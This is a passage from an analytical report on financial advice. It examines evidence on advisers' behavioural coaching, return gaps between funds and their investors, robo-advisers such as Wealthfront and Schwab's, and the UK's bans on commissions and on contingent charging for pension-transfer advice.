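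The coaching figure matters most, but none of its sources compares clients with and without a coach. Vanguard's 2019 version put the gain at 1% to 2%, drawing partly on 58,168 retirement accounts whose owners managed them without an adviser. Vanguard compared each account's return from 2008 to 2012 with that of a target-date fund, a ready-made mix of investments that becomes more cautious as the owner nears retirement. Owners who had switched money between funds at least once trailed the target-date fund by 1.5 percentage points a year, and the rest trailed it by 0.19.

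Vanguard assumed that the target-date fund offered some of the structure and guidance an adviser would have provided. The accounts show that people who switched did worse, although they may differ in other ways from people who didn't switch. But the accounts don't show whether an adviser would have stopped them. If anything, the comparison supports buying the target-date fund instead of hiring an adviser.

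Vanguard's other source is the gap between what funds earn and what their investors earn. In the 2019 version, this gap ranged from 0.13 to 2.45 percentage points a year across eleven types of fund.

### Two ways to measure a return

A time-weighted return is what a fund earned for someone who invested once and then did nothing. A money-weighted return gives more weight to periods when investors had more money in the fund. In *Mind the Gap 2026*, a yearly study by the research firm Morningstar, Ptak (2026) estimates that US funds returned 9.9% a year over the decade to 2025, while the average dollar in them earned 8.7%. The 1.2-point gap reflects when investors moved money in and out of the funds, and is not necessarily the cost of bad decisions.

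Suppose a client puts $10,000 into a fund, which has a lucky year and gains 25%. The client then receives a $10,000 bonus and adds it to the fund. In the second year, the fund gains 5%, which is about what anyone should have expected, and the client ends up with $23,625. The time-weighted return is

√(1.25 × 1.05) − 1 = 14.6% a year.

The money-weighted return is the rate r that solves

10,000(1 + r)² + 10,000(1 + r) = 23,625,

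which is 11.6%. The gap is almost three percentage points, yet the client did nothing wrong. They could not have invested the bonus before they had it. An adviser who persuaded them to leave it in an account that paid no interest would have closed the gap completely and made the client $500 poorer.

A gap can also come from a mistake. If a client has $20,000 in a fund that falls 20% and then gains 25%, selling half at the bottom and keeping the proceeds in cash costs the client $2,000. The fund's time-weighted return is zero, but the client's money-weighted return from it is −6.5%. We can't tell from the size of a gap whether a mistake caused it.

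Hayley (2014), in *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns*, separates two causes of the gap between an investment's return and its investors' dollar-weighted return. Investors who add money before poor returns lose wealth. If they add money after good returns, the calculation gives those earlier returns less weight, but this doesn't reduce their wealth. Hayley calls the second effect hindsight bias and finds that it explains most of the gap for mainstream American shares.

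Later studies disagree about how much of the estimated cost of bad timing remains. Muñoz and Vicente (2018), in *Hindsight effect*, find that removing the bias lowers the estimate for US share funds between 1990 and 2016 from 1.80 to 0.71 percentage points a year. Hayley (2018), in *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects*, argues that even the corrected figures can overstate bad timing. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, re-examine Morningstar's 2025 study and put the cost at 0.10 points instead of 1.2.

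On $100,000, these estimates come to between $100 and $710 a year, so preventing the average investor's timing errors would not cover a $960 fee. But Riley (2026), who co-wrote the Fulkerson study, cautions in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* that some people and some funds may still lose a meaningful amount. A client who sold everything in March 2020 may be one of them, and coaching could be worth a great deal to that client and little to most others.

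Riley's explanation also changes how harmful return chasing looks. If fund returns were random, people who chased past winners would show a large return gap, but their future returns would be no worse than anyone else's. The client who wants the technology fund would still pay more in fees and take more risk by holding a single industry, and those are better reasons for an adviser to argue against the fund than the return gap.

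Morningstar has become cautious too. Ptak points out that investing part of every pay packet can create a gap between a fund's returns and its investors' returns, and warns against treating the results as proof that individual investors are foolish.

Using the gap to show what advisers are worth has a simpler problem. Kinniry and colleagues say that advised clients hold the overwhelming majority of fund assets, so most of the gap, whatever its cause, arose in portfolios that already had an adviser.

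### Advised clients when markets fall

An ideal test of whether coaching works would follow similar people with and without advisers through a market crash. Evidence from outside the industry only partly meets that standard, and it is not encouraging.

In *The Ability of Investors to Time Purchases and Sales of Mutual Funds* (2017), the consultants Padmanabhan, Panis and Tardiff compared funds with sales charges, which people usually buy through a broker, with funds that had none. Their recent data covered 2007 to 2016, including the financial crisis. In US share and single-industry funds, buyers of funds with sales charges lost 1.12 percentage points a year more to timing than buyers of funds without them. They also broadly confirmed earlier findings of a similar difference for 1991 to 2004.

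Hindsight bias affects this study as well, so the 1.12 points are not a reliable measure of lost wealth. But hindsight bias arises when money follows past returns, and coaches are supposed to stop clients from chasing returns. Even if the extra gap were entirely hindsight bias, it would suggest that brokers' clients were at least as prone to chase returns as everyone else. A more serious weakness is that some of the comparison group also had advisers, because many advisers on asset-based fees use funds without sales charges. The study is evidence about brokers paid by commission, and fee-based advisers may do better.

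Weber and Dorn found that people who invested only through fund managers were more likely to leave the market during the financial crisis, which supports the same conclusion. But a fund manager is not a coach and may never speak to the investor. The Canadian records suggest another difficulty, since advisers who chase returns with their own savings are unlikely to talk clients out of doing the same.

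For 2020 and the market falls since, Kinniry and colleagues rely on totals for the whole fund industry. In the 2025 version, they report that the split between shares and bonds has been remarkably stable over the past seven to ten years, despite two bear markets, whereas investors used to hold the largest proportion in shares at the peak and the smallest at the bottom. They think advisers are partly responsible, but they also mention other possible causes, including the spread of products that restore the mix automatically. The effects of these causes cannot be separated from those of coaching using industry totals.

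Vanguard also interprets opposite results as support for advisers. In the 2022 version, it reports that the return gap widened in 2020 and concludes that clients need coaching. In the 2025 version, it reports that investors stayed disciplined and concludes that coaching has worked. Both conclusions could be true, but it is hard to see what result would have counted against advisers.

### What clients say they value

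*Client Connect* (Johnston, Zumbo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,006 Swiss investors with advisers and 224 Swiss advisers. This is another Vanguard study, and its sample excludes investors who had stopped using an adviser. About 70% of the investors said they valued an adviser who helped them avoid reacting to every market movement, and about as many valued help resisting the urge to chase returns. Most investors (73%) and even more advisers (90%) thought coaching had improved investors' results.

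These answers show that people like the idea of being restrained, but they may feel differently when an adviser doesn't share their enthusiasm for a particular fund.

Johnston and colleagues asked investors what mattered most in working with an adviser. Investors ranked tailored advice first, followed by the cost of investing, clear fees, the adviser's knowledge and investment performance. Advisers also thought tailored advice mattered most to clients, but they ranked performance second. Coaching was not in either group's top five, though it may not have been one of the options.

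Investors are also poor judges of what they receive. On average, the Swiss investors believed their adviser added 6.0 percentage points a year after fees, twice the figure Vanguard promotes. They thought that without the adviser's interventions, they would have lost 12% of their portfolio in each of the past three years, or almost a third in total. In Britain, 94% of advised investors believed their adviser had helped their portfolio grow, according to Vanguard's *Client Connect* (2025).

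Clients probably cannot judge coaching well. As Kinniry and colleagues observe, no client statement records what would have happened if the client had sold. A good coach and a merely reassuring one may therefore look the same, and clients may be paying for the reassurance described in the *Money Doctors* model. In the Swiss survey, 67% said that working with an adviser gave them peace of mind. Clients buy coaching in one package with tax planning, paperwork and someone to call, so we cannot tell from the fee how much they would pay just to be contradicted.

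### Which contradictions an adviser can afford

An adviser who tells a client not to sell in a crash is being candid if they have good reason to think selling is a mistake. But this kind of candour is unusually easy to sell, because the adviser opposes what the client wants today by appealing to the client's stated long-term goals. It also protects the adviser's income. The table compares this advice with less convenient advice for the client with $100,000 and a 0.96% fee.

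| What the adviser says | What it contradicts | Direct effect on the yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Don't take your money out now that it has fallen to $70,000 | An impulse | Keeps $672 |
| Don't switch to the technology fund | An impulse | None |
| You can't afford to retire at 55 | The client's goal | None |
| Use $40,000 to pay off your loan | The wish to invest | Loses $384 |
| One cheap fund would do, and you don't need me | The adviser's own service | Loses $960 |

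Vanguard is open about the commercial benefit. Kinniry and colleagues tell advisers in the 2022 version that keeping clients' assets is "paramount" in a fee-based business. Winning a client and writing a financial plan are expensive, so the adviser doesn't make much money unless the client stays for several years.

This incentive doesn't make the advice wrong, and it is probably good for clients that their advisers lose money when clients panic. But it suggests that advisers will coach more in a crash than in a boom, as the *Money Doctors* model implies for those on asset-based fees. The Swiss survey fits this prediction: 65% of advisers said they often discussed how to react to volatile markets, but only 38% often discussed the harm done by return chasing. However, clients also considered return chasing less important, so advisers may have been discussing what their clients cared about.

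We can learn little from coaching about the last row of the table. Vanguard used a target-date fund as a stand-in for an adviser, and some clients might do well to buy that fund instead of hiring an adviser. An adviser who told them so would not contradict anything they believe, but would lose the whole fee.

The hardest case for a coach may be a client who panics for a good reason. Kinniry and colleagues accept that when markets fall, clients may abandon a portfolio that is too risky for them. The usual advice to stay invested could then be wrong, and a candid adviser would have to admit that the original plan they helped write was a mistake.

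## Robo-advisers and the demand for low-conflict advice

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses an algorithm to choose and manage a client's investments. It usually buys cheap index funds and charges about a third of what a human adviser does. Robo-advisers have grown quickly, but human advisers still manage far more money. If price and conflicts of interest were the main barriers to candid advice, robo-advisers should have taken much of the market by now.

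### From questionnaire to portfolio

The client starts with an online questionnaire. Wealthfront, one of the first American robo-advisers, asks how the client would react to a large fall in the market. It also asks whether they care more about maximising gains or minimising losses, or care about both equally, according to *Robo-advising* (2019). The answers, along with the client's age and goals, produce a risk score, which determines how much of the portfolio goes into shares.

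The calculation usually builds on the economist Harry Markowitz's method for finding the portfolio with the highest expected return at each level of risk. In the simplest case, the client divides their money between a stock index fund and a safe account. The best share to put in the fund is

R/(aσ),

where R and σ are the fund's risk premium and variance, as in the *Money Doctors* model, and a is the client's aversion to risk. If R is 5% and σ is 0.04, a client with an a of 2.5 should put 50% in the fund, and a more cautious client with an a of 5 should put in 25%. Real services apply the same idea to several kinds of shares and bonds, and tend to keep the details secret.

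In that model, R is what clients believe it to be, but a robo-adviser uses the company's own estimate of R and takes only a from the client. Someone excited about technology shares therefore gets the same portfolio as an equally cautious person who has never thought about them. This rules out the most direct form of catering. However, a client may still overstate their risk tolerance during a boom and get a riskier portfolio as a result.

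The algorithm then keeps the portfolio close to its target. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20% while the bonds stay flat. Shares now make up 64% of the portfolio, so the algorithm sells $4,800 of them and buys bonds. Selling what recently rose is the opposite of return chasing, and the algorithm does it without anyone having to persuade the client.

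Robo-advisers typically charge a fraction of a percent of assets each year. At 0.30%, a client with $100,000 pays $300 a year, compared with $960 for the average human adviser. The fee still rewards the company for gathering assets, but more weakly. If a client withdraws $40,000 to pay off a loan, the company loses $120 a year in fees, while the average human adviser would lose $384.

### A small part of a large market

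*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) reports that in 2017 Wealthfront managed about $9 billion for 171,000 customers and its rival Betterment managed about $12 billion for 306,000. Wealthfront listed on Nasdaq in December 2025 and reported $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April 2026 (Wealthfront, 2026).

Only about half of Wealthfront's client assets are managed investments. Crowdfund Insider's *Wealthfront Reports Latest Financial Results, Highlighting Steady Business Growth* puts the company's investment portfolios at $48.7 billion in January 2026 and its cash accounts at $45.4 billion, with 1.42 million clients in total. The cash accounts brought in most of the revenue.

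This is fast growth, although rising share prices explain part of it. But human advisers in the United States manage tens of trillions of dollars, and the assets on Wealthfront's platform equal less than 1% of that total. Some large firms have also left the business. In 2024, JPMorgan closed its automated service, and Goldman Sachs transferred its automated accounts to Betterment.

The most successful early robo-adviser, Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, is a hybrid service. An algorithm manages the portfolio, but a human adviser explains the plan before the client signs up and remains available afterwards. The service managed $115 billion in February 2019, more than all other robo-advisers combined, according to *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024).

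### Schwab's free robo-adviser

Automated advice can also have conflicts of interest. Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee, but from March 2015 to November 2018 its portfolios held 6% to 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). The cash went to Schwab's own bank, which profited by lending it out.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. The SEC said Schwab had chosen the amount to make up for charging no fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). Schwab's internal analyses had shown that this much cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden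 Fees* (2022). Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the charges.

Schwab defended the product as a way for investors to avoid an advisory fee by letting the firm hold some of their money in cash, in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022). That could be a reasonable bargain if clients understood it. If a client with $100,000 holds 15% in cash, and the bank earns two percentage points more on that cash than it pays the client, the bank makes $300 a year. That is the same as a 0.30% fee, but the client never sees a bill. Naive clients in Inderst and Ottaviani's model pay for advice in much the same way.

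*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) warns that companies may design the sign-up process to sell clients premium services they don't need, which is a less visible conflict of interest. Many clients could not easily detect this because most robo-advisers don't reveal how their recommendation systems work. An algorithm treats similar clients alike, which human advisers may not do, but any bias in it will affect all of those clients.

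### A free tool for Indian investors

D'Acunto and colleagues studied an automated tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. Unlike most robo-advisers, it recommended individual shares instead of index funds and required clients to approve the trades, which they could do with one click. The tool was free, so the study tests whether people seek and follow automated advice, but not whether they will pay for it.

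Clients who used the tool had more money invested and traded more than those who did not. Its effects depended on how many stocks they already owned. Those with only one or two roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those with more than ten traded more and paid the brokerage more in fees, but their returns did not improve.

D’Acunto and colleagues also measured three common biases before and after people used the tool:

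| Bias | Reduction after using the tool |
|---|---|
| Selling winners more readily than losers | about 30% |
| Selling the best performer more readily than middling ones | about 26% |
| Buying shares that have just risen | about 1.2% |

The last figure is weak evidence that automated advice does little about return chasing, because the researchers looked only at the five trading days before each purchase, and on that measure the average investor was not chasing trends to begin with. A client who wants a technology fund after a very good year is making a different mistake, because he is chasing returns over a much longer period. The tool might even have encouraged this, since it relied on three years of past prices and probably favoured shares that had risen a lot.

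Clients who used the tool may have been planning to change how they traded anyway. To check this, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The reductions in bias also appeared in this comparison, but the average fall in volatility did not. The comparison isn't quite random, because it leaves out people who answered the phone and declined. The median user tried the tool only once, so few people can have relied on it as a regular adviser.

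### Paying Vanguard to undo one's own decisions

Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 investors who had managed their own money at Vanguard and then signed up for its hybrid service between 2015 and 2017. These investors' portfolios changed a great deal.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Money in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Money in cash | 19% | 2% |
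| Yearly fund expenses | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The clients' return for each unit of risk rose by 16.1%, mainly because their portfolios became less risky. People who had held few shares, few index funds and few foreign investments gained the most. Rossi and Utkus call these results descriptive, since clients chose when to sign up. The portfolio changes are easier to attribute to the service, because the algorithm made the trades. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

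These clients paid to have their own decisions reversed. The service charged most of them 0.30% a year, so a client with $100,000 paid $300 for advice that saved $130 in fund expenses, a net cost of $170 a year before counting any other benefit. This is some of the better evidence that people will pay to be contradicted, at least by a company they already know. But these clients already had nearly half their money in index funds, so many probably agreed with much of Vanguard's advice before they heard it.

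The service also largely avoided the problem seen in the German free-advice experiment, where most clients who asked for advice then ignored it. Vanguard's clients had to agree only once, and the trades then happened automatically.

In an earlier draft of *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) report that only 31% of the 319,147 people who showed an interest in Vanguard's robo-adviser signed up. Those with expensive funds and volatile portfolios were more likely to sign up, and they generally had the most to gain, the reverse of the German pattern. However, the figures cover only people who had already considered taking advice, and many of those who most needed it may never have looked.

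### What the human adviser adds

In Vanguard's service, people who got an appointment with a human adviser in the month they began enrolling were about seven percentage points more likely to sign up. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the human adviser matters. It studies a large American hybrid service that assigned clients to advisers according to workload, which made the match close to random. The algorithm chose the portfolios, and the choice of adviser had no significant effect on what clients held or earned.

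A client's adviser affected whether the client stayed, especially when markets fell. Advisers who kept more clients met them more often in normal times, while the others became more active only after poor returns, when it was too late. Among clients who left, those with less successful advisers more often said they disagreed with the service's method or wanted to manage their own money, while those with more successful advisers more often blamed the cost.

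Greig and colleagues estimate that, apart from any effect on clients' confidence in the returns, a more successful adviser is worth about 0.3% of the portfolio a year to clients, roughly the service's entire fee. They suggest that clients may distrust automation less or enjoy feeling looked after. A human adviser seems to help some clients stick with advice they might otherwise reject. Reassurance can also keep clients, so this doesn't mean that the adviser was more candid.

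Surveys also suggest that people want more from an adviser than a portfolio. Utkus, interviewed in Rational Reminder's *Episode 336*, says that people mainly wanted peace of mind, access to an expert and someone to take over the work. Clients of traditional advisers valued investment management least, and that is the service robo-advisers provide most cheaply. In Vanguard's *The value of human and robo advice*, 88% of robo-advised investors said they would be willing to switch to a human. That doesn't mean they plan to switch, and Vanguard presents the result to human advisers as a business opportunity.

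General distrust of algorithms is a less convincing explanation for slow growth. Morningstar's *Do investors trust advice from algorithm?* (2019) describes a British survey of 1,800 people, who tended to reject a robo-adviser's advice. But Wealth Professional's *Investors may be more partial to having machines manage their portfolios* describes an American survey of 800 people, who had more confidence in advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both surveys used hypothetical situations.

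### Other reasons for slow growth

Low prices attract only people who notice them. In a national survey that Utkus describes, 70% of respondents wouldn't say how much they paid for advice, and the rest gave answers averaging 6.7% a year. A few answers as high as 90% inflated that average, but many people clearly had no idea what they paid. Someone who doesn't know they pay $960 has little reason to look for a service that charges $300. Utkus guesses that people change advisers only about once a decade, so they may be slow to switch even when the difference in price is large.

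Affordability still matters for some people. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, find that when a major American robo-adviser lowered its minimum investment, participation by middle-class households rose by 110%. Poorer households did not respond. At least some people had wanted the service but couldn't get it, so it is unlikely that everyone who doesn't use a robo-adviser prefers a human.

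Finding clients is also expensive relative to the fees each one pays. Wealthfront's investment portfolios average about $34,000 per client, although some clients hold only cash. At a fee of 0.25%, that brings in about $86 a year, so it would take more than three years to recover $300 spent on advertising to win a client. Word of mouth is cheaper, and Wealthfront's chief executive credits it with helping the company grow. But a bank or fund company can offer the same service to its existing customers, as Vanguard did. Slow growth among independent robo-advisers may therefore partly reflect the cost of reaching clients. Because hybrid services have spread, human advisers' totals also now include some automated advice.

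These explanations can all be partly true, and the market totals can't show how much each one matters. The totals are also a poor measure of demand for candid advice, because robo-advisers rarely challenge a client's decisions. The client who wants a technology fund can put $80,000 into a robo-adviser's index funds and use the other $20,000 to buy the technology fund through a broker. The robo-adviser has no record of that purchase, so it can't explain why it is a mistake. Clients who pay $240 a year for this service may value its low price and convenience without wanting an adviser who contradicts them.

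## The British commission ban and the advice gap

American savers can still choose between advisers who earn commissions and advisers who charge fees. British savers lost that choice at the end of 2012, when regulators banned commissions on new investment advice. The ban mainly tests whether people will pay for advice once they can see the price. A later rule on pension transfers went further by requiring advisers to charge the same fee whether they recommended transferring or doing nothing.

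### What the ban covered

The ban was part of the Retail Distribution Review, a set of reforms that Britain's financial regulator began planning in 2006. Advisers could no longer take payment from the provider of the product they recommended and had to charge the client instead. They also had to hold a higher minimum qualification and tell clients whether their advice was "independent" or "restricted" to certain products or providers. Similar rules for platforms, the online services through which people buy and hold funds, took effect in April 2014.

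The reforms still allowed advisers to charge asset-based fees and people to buy investments without advice. Trail commissions on older sales also continued, which partly explains why commission made up 56% of advisers' investment revenue in 2013 and still made up 16% in 2019. Insurance that pays out on death or illness was exempt, and *Please advise me* (2025), a paper by a working party of British actuaries, notes that sellers of this insurance still earn commission.

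More importantly for candid advice, advisers could still make their fee conditional on the client buying something. Most firms did this, according to findings by the consultancy Europe Economics in the *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) from the current regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Suppose a client has £100,000 and the adviser charges 2.4% for initial advice, the average in 2019. The adviser earns £2,400 if the client invests and nothing if the candid advice is to leave the money where it is. Advisers therefore still had a reason to prefer a sale to no sale, even though the ban had removed their reason to prefer one company's fund to another's.

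### Products, prices and ongoing fees

The ban seems to have changed what advisers sold. Europe Economics found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. The growth of platforms probably contributed, but it cannot fully explain why the mix changed so abruptly just as the rules took effect. This shift is what we would expect if commissions had been distorting advice.

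Product prices also fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. But advice became more expensive for at least some clients, and in 2014 it was too early to say whether clients were paying less overall.

The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reports prices from a survey of 311 firms. Ongoing advice cost an average of 0.8% a year, on top of the initial charge of 2.4%. Including the cost of the investments themselves, clients paid about 1.9% a year, compared with 0.8% for automated services.

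Advisers showed little sign of competing on price. More than 80% of ongoing services charged exactly 0.5%, 0.75% or 1% a year. Those charging 1% did not offer noticeably more than those charging 0.5%, a difference of £750 a year on £150,000. Most firms lost fewer than 5% of their regular clients to rivals each year, and fewer than a quarter strongly agreed that competitive pricing was key to winning and keeping clients.

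Clients may not have noticed the difference. Even after advisers had to charge clients directly, only 24% of people who had recently taken advice strongly agreed that they understood what it cost, and many judged the value of the advice by how well their investments had done. Still, 72% of those who had paid a fee thought it was about right or good value.

Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice put more than 90% of new clients into an ongoing service. Most firms told the FCA that this was the client's choice. But in interviews, people generally said they wanted help with a particular decision, except when they had a portfolio to manage. The FCA worried that ongoing advice had become the default and that some clients were paying for a service they did not need. A client who agrees to an ongoing fee and then forgets about it is in much the same position as one who pays a trail commission.

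The FCA also checked the quality of advice in 2016 and judged 93% of it suitable. Some of the unsuitable advice was to switch products unnecessarily. The check covered only one period after the ban, so it doesn't show whether the ban improved advice. It also doesn't show whether advisers had become more candid, since suitable advice need not be candid.

### Who is in the advice gap?

Critics feared that the ban would create an advice gap, leaving many people who would benefit from advice unable to get it at a price they would pay. In 2014, the FCA saw little evidence that advice had become much less available, since most advisers were willing to take on more clients. But it accepted that "revealing the true cost of advice" had led some people to ask whether it was good value and "in some cases conclude it does not". The FCA thought this might be the right conclusion for many of them.

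The advisers' trade body, APFA (2014), replied that the number of advisers had fallen since the reforms. By 2019, there were about 36,400, slightly more than the estimated 35,000 in 2012. However, some banks and other advisers had left the market in the run-up to the ban, so a comparison starting in 2012 may miss part of the ban's effect.

About 8% of adults took regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year before the FCA's 2020 survey, up from 6% in 2017. Both figures come from several years after the ban, so they can't show how many people gave up advice when it began.

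*Please advise me* argues that a huge advice gap has opened since the ban. To show what people lose by going without advice, it cites research in which those who took advice between 2001 and 2006 gained nearly £48,000 more over ten years than those who did not. People who seek advice may differ from others in ways that also make them richer, so the advice may not account for the whole difference. They also took that advice before the ban, so the estimate, if it is right, suggests that advice was worth having even when commissions paid for much of it.

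Part of the disagreement is about whether to count people who have never wanted an adviser. In 2020, the FCA asked people who had at least £10,000 to invest, or who were about to draw on a pension of that size, why they had not taken advice. About two-thirds said they did not need it or could decide for themselves, and 22% had not thought about it. Some of them may be wrong, such as those who are sure they should buy a technology fund. But cheaper advice won't help people who don't think they need any, so for them the market fails at the step of seeking advice.

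Other people would like advice but cannot get it at a price they will pay. Most survey respondents who were willing to pay expected to pay no more than £250, however much they had to invest. At the average initial rate of 2.4%, a client with £25,000 would pay £600, but firms said that taking on a new client and gathering the necessary information cost them about £1,000. A firm would need a client with about £42,000 to cover that cost. Firms therefore have good reason to prefer richer clients, and 40% set a formal minimum for new ones.

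The remaining group had been paying through commissions without realising it and gave up advice when they saw the price. The ban affected these people most directly, but neither evaluation includes a count of them. Europe Economics thought the ban had probably added only a limited number to this group, because most firms charged a fee only when a client invested.

It is also hard to say whether these people made a mistake. Based on Inderst and Ottaviani's model, they seem to have thought the advice was worth less than the fee. They may have been right if the old advice was mainly a sales pitch, but wrong if it would have stopped them from panicking in the next crash.

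The FCA has become more concerned about access to advice. *Please advise me* quotes it as saying in 2023 that advice was often out of reach "for all but the already wealthy". The actuaries suggest letting clients pay through the product again, partly because people dislike the risk of paying for advice and then not buying anything. This might help people who cannot afford an upfront fee, but advisers would again earn nothing for telling a client not to buy.

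### Paying to be told not to transfer a pension

Britain has tried to remove that incentive in one part of the market. A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life, which usually rises with inflation. Its owner can permanently exchange it for a sum in a defined-contribution pension, where the income depends on investment performance. This became more tempting in 2015, when the government gave people more freedom over how to spend defined-contribution pensions. To protect pension owners, the law requires anyone giving up guaranteed benefits worth more than £30,000 to take advice first.

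The FCA thought most people would be better off keeping their guaranteed pension. But many advisers used contingent charging, earning a fee only if the client transferred. Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) report in *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* that advisers recommended a transfer to 69% of clients between April 2015 and September 2018.

MoneyAge's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers* reports that about 68% of clients transferred their pensions at firms that used contingent charging, compared with 28% at firms that did not. The advice may not explain all of this difference, because people who had already decided to transfer may have looked for a firm that would charge them only if they did.

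The FCA at first delayed a decision on banning contingent charging for advice on defined benefit pension transfers, as Professional Pensions' *FCA delays decision on DB transfer contingent charging ban* reported. It proposed a ban in 2019, after a scandal over transfers out of the British Steel pension scheme and others, and the ban took effect on 1 October 2020. Firms must now charge the same for this advice whether or not the client transfers, except for some people in serious ill health or financial difficulty who could not otherwise pay.

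The table shows the adviser's income from a client with a pension worth £350,000. It uses the 2% fee the FCA assumed in its calculations and the average ongoing fee of 0.8%.

| | "Transfer" | "Keep your pension" |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fee before the ban | £7,000 | £0 |
| Initial fee after the ban, at the same rate | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Ongoing fee, if the client agrees to one | £2,800 a year | £0 |

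The last row shows that the ban removed only part of the conflict of interest. An adviser who recommends a transfer may then earn fees for twenty or thirty years.

The FCA also introduced a shorter service called abridged advice. The adviser assesses the client's finances and attitude to risk, and can then either recommend keeping the pension or say that it is unclear whether the client should transfer it. The adviser cannot recommend a transfer, so a client who still wants to consider one has to get full advice.

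Bridger and colleagues, who work for the FCA, compared the market before and after the ban:

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Clients advised in a year | 58,956 (to March 2020) | 36,216 (to March 2022) |
| Transfers in a year | 32,452 | 22,434 |
| Average fee for full advice to transfer | about £6,900 | about £7,100 by September 2022 |
| Average fee for full advice not to transfer | often nothing | up to about £4,000 |
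| Share of transferring clients who agreed to ongoing advice | about 75% | 60% to 66% |

Some people paid thousands of pounds for advice not to transfer. This is the clearest evidence from Britain that such advice can command a substantial price. But these clients could not transfer without taking advice, and many presumably hoped the adviser would agree with them. The result shows that people will pay for advice they may not like when they need it to get something they want.

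Many people may have been unwilling to take that risk, but the number of clients could also have fallen for other reasons. Bridger and colleagues compared firms that had used contingent charging with firms that had not, and estimated that the ban led 195 firms to stop giving this advice by September 2022. With one of their other methods, they found no clear effect. The pandemic, closer supervision and the rising cost of firms' insurance against claims also reduced the market. Interest rates on government bonds rose from late 2021, which reduced the sums pension schemes offered to people who left. In the year to March 2024, there were only 3,981 transfers.

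Firms may also have turned away people they expected to advise against transferring. After the ban, the share of full-advice clients who were advised to transfer rose at first, though not if people advised against it through abridged advice are included. The number of clients advised against transferring after full advice also fell. The ban was meant to make advisers more willing to recommend against a transfer, but it may have led them to take on fewer of the people who needed that recommendation.

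Abridged advice partly made up for this. Firms charged an average of £600 to £900 for a recommendation not to transfer, but the most common price was zero. Perhaps they gave this advice away to find clients for the full service. If so, some people could get candid advice because the firm hoped to sell them something else.

Most clients seem to have followed the advice. Just over 12% of those told not to transfer insisted on doing so, whereas most of the German brokerage customers who accepted free advice ignored it. The British clients had an easier task, because they could follow the advice by doing nothing. Some may also have gone to another adviser.

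The evaluation does not show whether the advice improved, because Bridger and colleagues did not measure its suitability. Collecting that evidence would have been expensive for firms, and it would have been hard to interpret. Fewer people transferred, which is probably good if most should have kept their pensions. But some of those who stayed may have been among the minority who would have gained by transferring.

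### Free guidance and targeted support

Since 2015, Pension Wise has offered free, impartial guidance to people aged 50 or over with a defined-contribution pension, so price cannot explain why some of them don't use it. The service explains their options but doesn't recommend one. In the FCA's 2020 survey, about 3% of adults had used it in the previous year. Take-up among eligible people must have been higher, because many adults were too young or had the wrong kind of pension. Many others had no pension decision to make that year.

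Being prompted to seek advice may matter as much as its price. Some people told the FCA's researchers that bank branch staff used to encourage them to get help with their finances. Europe Economics also found that bank advisers had been good at persuading people to invest when they hadn't been thinking about it. Those advisers had products to sell, so their departure may have protected some customers from bad advice while leaving others with nobody to encourage them to seek help.

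The latest attempt to reach such people is targeted support. Since 6 April 2026, authorised banks, pension providers and other firms have been able to make what the FCA describes as suggestions designed for groups of customers with similar characteristics. For example, a bank might suggest investing to customers with a lot of cash. Firms don't have to assess each person's circumstances in full, but Financial Reporter's *FCA sets out timeline for targeted support introduction* explains that they should make a suggestion only when it puts the customer in a better position. The FCA estimates that about 23 million people get too little advice or guidance, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA opens authorisation gateway for targeted support*.

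Firms were slow to apply for authorisation to offer targeted support. Thirteen had applied by July, up from seven in March, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026). Barclays received permission in September and planned a "carefully controlled rollout", according to Professional Adviser's *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation* (2026). These figures do not measure how many savers will act on the support. The FCA intends to review the scheme within two years, according to CMS's *Targeted support*.

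On 1 December 2026, the FCA also published new rules and guidance to make simpler advice easier to provide. It expects firms to offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people as a result (FCA, *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions*, 2026). The industry cautiously welcomed the plans for this "limited scope" advice (Sebastian, *FCA plans for limited scope advice cautiously welcomed by industry*, 2026). In the 2020 evaluation, some firms said they had tried simpler advice but dropped it because few clients wanted it. Others had never offered it because taking on a new client cost almost as much as it did for full advice.

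Targeted support avoids much of that cost, and it can reach people who would never look for an adviser. But a suggestion written for a whole group is unlikely to show one customer that their own plan is a mistake. The firm may also have investments to sell, so customers will still have to judge whether moving their savings would be good for them or mainly for the firm.

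## Commission bans in the Netherlands, Australia and India

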